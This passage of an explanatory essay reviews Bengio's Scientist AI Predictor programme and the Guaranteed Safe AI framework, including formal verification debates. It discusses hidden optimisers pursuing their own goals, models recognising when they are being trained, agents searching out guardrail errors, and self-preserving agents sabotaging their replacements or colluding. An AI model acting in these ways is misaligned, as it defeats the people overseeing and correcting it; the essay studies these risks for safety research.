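The paper proposes tests for several of these assumptions. Developers could train many networks and look for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Developers could also check whether signals available during training, such as gradients, predict which networks belong to a harmless stand-in for the dangerous set. If the signals do predict this, C_bad may be large.

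### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

The most serious threat to the sparsity argument is a hidden optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal and predicts well as a means to it. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, another LessWrong post, argues that the best predictor of rich data may well be a system that plans, because planning is more general than any collection of rules of thumb. A commenter objected that developers fit a model to past observations and extend it to new ones, rather than asking a ready-made planner for forecasts. That is a fair description of training, but the model that fits best could still be one that plans.

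A hidden optimiser would undermine the argument that coordinated errors are improbable because they require many coincidences, since a single goal can produce 10,000 of them. In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues replied that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down and so has less prior weight, and that pursuing such an agenda would use computation the network needs for prediction. The first reply supports the safety of the posterior, but not of the network trained to approximate it, because the network's weights aren't drawn from that prior.

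According to the 2026 reply, the origin of the errors does not matter, because a hidden optimiser can do harm only through answers that deviate from the posterior, and training always penalises those deviations. The penalty could be tiny if the errors affect only a few thousand questions among billions, so the paper requires training to give questions about harm a substantial weight. That helps, but a network could still answer accurately in training and deviate only in situations that training never covered.

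Such a network would benefit from recognising when it is in training. LawZero researchers found that ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect and locate artificial disturbances in their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. One of these disturbances imitates dropout, a technique developers sometimes use during training, so a model could treat dropout as a clue that it is being trained.

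A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bengio's 2025 paper doubted that danger requires a hidden goal. The commenter argued that a powerful enough system will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that flaws in its picture of the world could have the same effect as persistent goals. The 2026 definition partly answers this objection, because it classes a Predictor as dangerous based on its effects rather than its goals. But the safety argument still requires such flaws to be rare within each loss band.

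Another difficulty is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has worked out internally when its training data never show the answer. A network might detect that a drug trial is fraudulent and still report what a trusting reader would conclude. In the 2026 design, the Explainer writes its reasoning as sentences, and the Predictor's estimates for those sentences help determine the answer. This method cannot elicit knowledge that the network is unable to put into words, and the paper calls the problem only partly solved.

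In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that a weaker property is enough for safety. The system may fail to report something it has worked out, but people can trust its confident answers, given enough data and computing power. In the 2026 paper's version, with a tolerance of 2%, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 99% when the posterior is below 98%, or a probability below 1% when the posterior is above 2%. The paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare on the questions people ask in use, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on those same questions, which is most of what needs to be shown. The result also may not cover an agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes, because such an agent will not ask typical questions.

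When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio cited the risk that the meaning of unobserved statements could drift. "The drug is safe" could come to mean "regulators consider the drug safe", which explains most records nearly as well. The 2026 paper argues that a wrong meaning would eventually conflict with measurements, translations and contradicting claims. It proposes to test this by asking the same question in different wordings and languages, and by comparing answers about what is true with answers about what someone said.

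Predictions can also make themselves true. A trusted system could put a bank's risk of failure at either 5% or 90% and be right, because depositors would stay calm at the first figure and withdraw their money at the second. In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This stops the answer from affecting the outcome it predicts, but the answer may be wrong once people do see it. The 2026 design has the Predictor estimate what would happen after each forecast the system might publish. Separate code then chooses among the forecasts that would prove accurate, using rules such as preferring the least harmful. The code is still choosing what happens to the bank, but people can audit its rules and dispute them. The Predictor must also be right about the effects of forecasts that are never published, which LawZero's overview describes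 as an open problem.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that the Predictor can also become the core of a capable agent with the same kind of guarantees. The Predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would choose actions accordingly. He acknowledges that he used to emphasise the non-agentic side of the work too much, although companies want agents.

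Bengio's early 2024 post left open how to stop an agent from searching out its guardrail's mistakes. Part of his answer now is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable its own figures are, so that the system can reject an action when those figures are unreliable. This works only if the reliability estimates stay accurate under the same search. An agent that picks the best-scoring of thousands of actions will tend to pick ones whose scores are too high, and some of those will also have error margins that are too narrow.

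Bengio says that the mathematics behind the Predictor carries over to such an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not show this, and the safety of agents built on the Predictor is outside its scope. The paper's approach lets separate code search, use tools and take actions while the Predictor stays unchanged. But the paper warns that training the Predictor on its own interactions, with feedback about their results, would bring back the pressure that consequence invariance is meant to remove.

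## What Bengio expects from AI reasoning and formal proof, compared with Guaranteed Safe AI

The theorems of 2024 and 2026 are about probabilities, and show that some risk stays below a given number if certain assumptions hold. Other researchers want a computer to prove that a particular AI system meets a written safety requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio wrote with 16 others, sets out a framework that covers both kinds of proof.

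### World model, specification, verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) system has three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs would affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks the system against the specification and produces evidence that others can inspect. One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier has to show that the risk from a given sequence stays below a cautious limit.

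For Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee in Guaranteed Safe AI can be a proof of zero risk, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as computing power grows. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 2: a learned distribution over causal models, which people test against known scientific theories | 4: a model with a formal proof that it simplifies physics soundly; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
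| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

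The paper puts Bengio's approach at Level 2 on the world model scale, or Level 4 if the model passes further checks. His plan to describe harm in ordinary language resembles Level 2 on the specification scale, where a black-box AI interprets a text. However, he wants the system to keep considering several interpretations.

Bengio's programme falls short of the verifier standard in the paper he co-wrote with Dalrymple and colleagues. According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, where someone can calculate after a finite amount of work how much remains unchecked. A method that converges but doesn't allow this calculation is at Level 6. The 2024 harm bound would arguably belong at Level 9 if someone could compute the posterior exactly and knew that the true theory was among the theories considered. It is closer to Level 6 when a neural network approximates the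 posterior and there is no reliable limit on the network's error.

### Searching for a dangerous theory or proving there is none

In the early 2024 post, Bengio considers two ways to establish that no plausible theory predicts serious harm from an action. One is to train a network to look for such theories and take some comfort if it finds none. Suppose it samples 10,000 theories from the posterior and none predicts harm. The developers can be 95% confident that harmful theories have a combined weight below about 0.0003. But this bound holds only if the samples really come from the posterior, so the problem of missing theories remains.

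Bengio writes that it would be "even better" for a network to construct a mathematical proof that no such theory exists. He credits this approach to his collaborator David Dalrymple and gives the example of a branch-and-bound certificate. To build one, a program divides the theories into groups. For each group, it calculates an upper bound on any theory's weight multiplied by its probability of harm. It discards groups whose bound is below the threshold and splits the others further. If it discards every group, the list of bounds is the certificate, and a second program can check it without repeating the search.

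Fewer than 1,000 theories can have a weight above a threshold of 0.001, because the weights cannot add up to more than 1. The hard part is proving that a list of these theories is complete when the candidates are computer programs of any length.

Bengio and Dalrymple are collaborators. The post cites a research thesis by Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The thesis became ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lists ARIA among its supporters.

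Bengio's later papers use proofs and arguments mainly to improve probability estimates. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his colleagues want people, or another AI, to be able to question each step of an explanation as scientists do in peer review. The 2026 paper treats a proof sketch as one of the unobserved statements that the Explainer proposes. Suppose the Predictor gives a conjecture a probability of 0.6 when asked directly. The Explainer then proposes a proof sketch, which the Predictor rates as 90% likely to be sound. If the conjecture has a 40% chance of being true even when the sketch fails, its probability becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.94. If the Predictor rates the sketch as only 10% likely to be sound, the conjecture's probability is 0.46. Once a statement has a finished proof, contextualization records it as a fact.

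The two routes could be combined, because "the posterior probability of harm from this action is below one in a million" is itself a mathematical claim. The prior and the data determine whether it is true, even if the harm depends on something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the Predictor estimates whether such claims are true, with a margin for error. That margin has to be smaller than the risk threshold. If the estimates can be wrong by 0.001, no estimate is low enough to show that a risk is below one in a million. A formal proof of the claim would remove this problem, but nobody knows how to produce one for a realistic posterior.

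### What each guarantee asks people to trust

| | 2024 harm bound | 2026 training bound | Formal GSAI certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The probability that a given action causes harm | The probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor | Violations of the specification, or their probability |
| Relative to what | The true theory, if it is on the list | The exact posterior | The stated world model |
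| Confidence | At least 1 − δ, for all actions and times together | The bound is itself a probability, but nobody has measured its two factors | Complete within the model, if the proof is valid |
| What people must trust | The prior, the computed posterior and the definition and record of harm | That both factors are small, and that the posterior recognises the hazards and is safe behind the guardrail | The world model, the specification, the proof checker and the match between the real machine and the one in the proof |

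Once a plan is proved safe in a world model, the remaining uncertainty is about whether the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If a plan is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

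This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. Renewal helps only if somebody corrects the model between periods. Otherwise, a hundred periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one period of 10,000. They also want monitors that detect when the world stops matching the model, and a simpler backup controller ready to take over, because some systems, such as a self-driving car on a motorway, can't safely just switch off.

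### What stronger theorem provers change

In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took specialists a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. They proposed training one model to translate published mathematics into a formal language and another to prove the translated statements, then training both on the successful proofs. They thought this fairly safe, because the prover would only add to a library of formal facts and would learn little about the world outside mathematics and computer science. In a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a commenter who appears to be the GSAI co-author Steve Omohundro predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

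AI has since gone well past that level. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computer checks that Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed the proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

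People can trust such a proof without reading 17 million lines, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. They need to understand the checker rather than the proof, but they must also make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and which mathematicians have understood in the same way for over a century. But "This machine will never make anything that starts an epidemic" has no agreed formal version. If somebody formalizes it incorrectly, a strong prover may well prove the incorrect version, and the checker will accept the proof.

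Stronger provers are most useful where the thing to verify is already a formal object, which mostly means software. One GSAI example is translating a program from C into Rust with a proof that both versions do the same thing. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, another GSAI co-author, describes a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. This proof was possible because addition has an exact definition.

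In Bengio's design, the ordinary code around the Predictor is the natural candidate for formal proof. A prover could show, for example, that this code never releases an answer the guardrail has rejected, but not that the Predictor's estimate of harm was right.

### The argument over formal verification

The best-known criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults. The tool did not cover the rest of the landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to roughly 40%.

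On the DNA machine, Dickson argues that proving an arbitrary new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated. The data needed to start such a simulation don't exist either. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

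A commenter on the essay replied that this attacks a claim Dalrymple and colleagues did not make. One of their near-term examples is a synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The correction is fair, and it is quite feasible to verify a machine that compares each order with a list of known genomes. But the list will not include a newly designed virus, and a customer could order a listed one in short pieces. The paper's more ambitious example, which limits the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, is still open to Dickson's objection. Dickson is less convincing in treating GSAI as mostly a search for failure rates of zero, since its definition explicitly allows probabilistic limits.

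*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, which a formal model at least puts in writing. For human behaviour, it suggests requiring the specification to hold for a range of things people might do, without predicting which they will do. These are good replies, although a wide enough range may leave the verifier unable to approve anything.

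They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a verifier needs one good enough to rule out every such plan.

Dickson doubted that AI would help in time, because the hardest work lies in modelling and specification rather than in proof. The mathematical results of 2026 do not contradict this, since Dickson had already accepted that AI was likely to get better at proving theorems. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that there are fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour. One of Young's results is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own outputs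 are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Omohundro's apparent reply to Dickson also applies here, since engineers do not have to verify every possible system and can design theirs to be easy to verify. Another commenter who favours programming this way still found the physical guarantees wildly unrealistic.

Bengio's probabilistic approach does not require simulating a body cell by cell. If a new virus resembles dangerous ones, a Predictor could give a high probability of harm, and a guardrail could block the order on that basis. But if the data contain no hint that a molecule is dangerous, the exact posterior will not show the danger either.

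*AI Safety* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI alongside independent verification and operational controls. Its example is an agent trying to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the consequences, and separate code would compare them with safety limits before allowing the installation. A formal proof could complement this by showing that the patch closes a particular security hole, while the Predictor would estimate whether a hospital's old equipment will still work afterwards.

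### Timing, cost and safer superintelligence

Dangerous agents might arrive before Bengio's programme is finished, so in 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a strategy they call "anytime preparedness". The plan is to develop weaker protections that can be built quickly alongside stronger ones that take longer, so that some improvement is ready whenever it is needed. The quick version adapts an existing language model to act as a guardrail, while the slow version trains a Predictor from scratch on contextualized data.

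*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* specifies that the Predictor does not start from a trained language model, though it recommends experiments that do, to test whether the method improves safety and reasoning. The 2026 bound depends on dangerous Predictors being rare among the networks from which training starts. That is plausible for random networks, but the argument does not carry over to a language model, which has already learned to imitate people, possibly including their drives and deceptions. The theorem therefore gives the least support to guardrails built from trained language models, which could be ready soonest.

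On cost, the same paper argues that a Predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns, using the same architecture, data and computing power. The authors have not tested this, and their comparison leaves out some likely expenses, such as converting the data and running the Predictor many times when it averages over several explanations. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for formal methods on the grounds that the main costs come once. Once good specifications and verification tools exist, checking the next system should be cheap, whereas developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new model.

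Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to help design safe superintelligent systems. He and his colleagues consider it particularly dangerous to let capable agents do this research instead. An agent with a goal of self-preservation has an incentive to sabotage the design of its replacement or pass its own goals on to it. People might not notice, because they would be relying on the agent for work too difficult for them. A Predictor with no stake in the outcome would lack that incentive. It could propose explanations, estimate what a new design would do and help choose informative experiments. But its estimates would be least reliable for systems unlike any in its data, such as a new superintelligence.

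In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". In his open letter that October, he urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. These statements are compatible because his optimism is about whether a safe design exists, while the letter is about what companies are building in the meantime. But the letter strengthens the objection about timing, since the colluding agents it describes are already on sale and LawZero's first products are not due until 2027.
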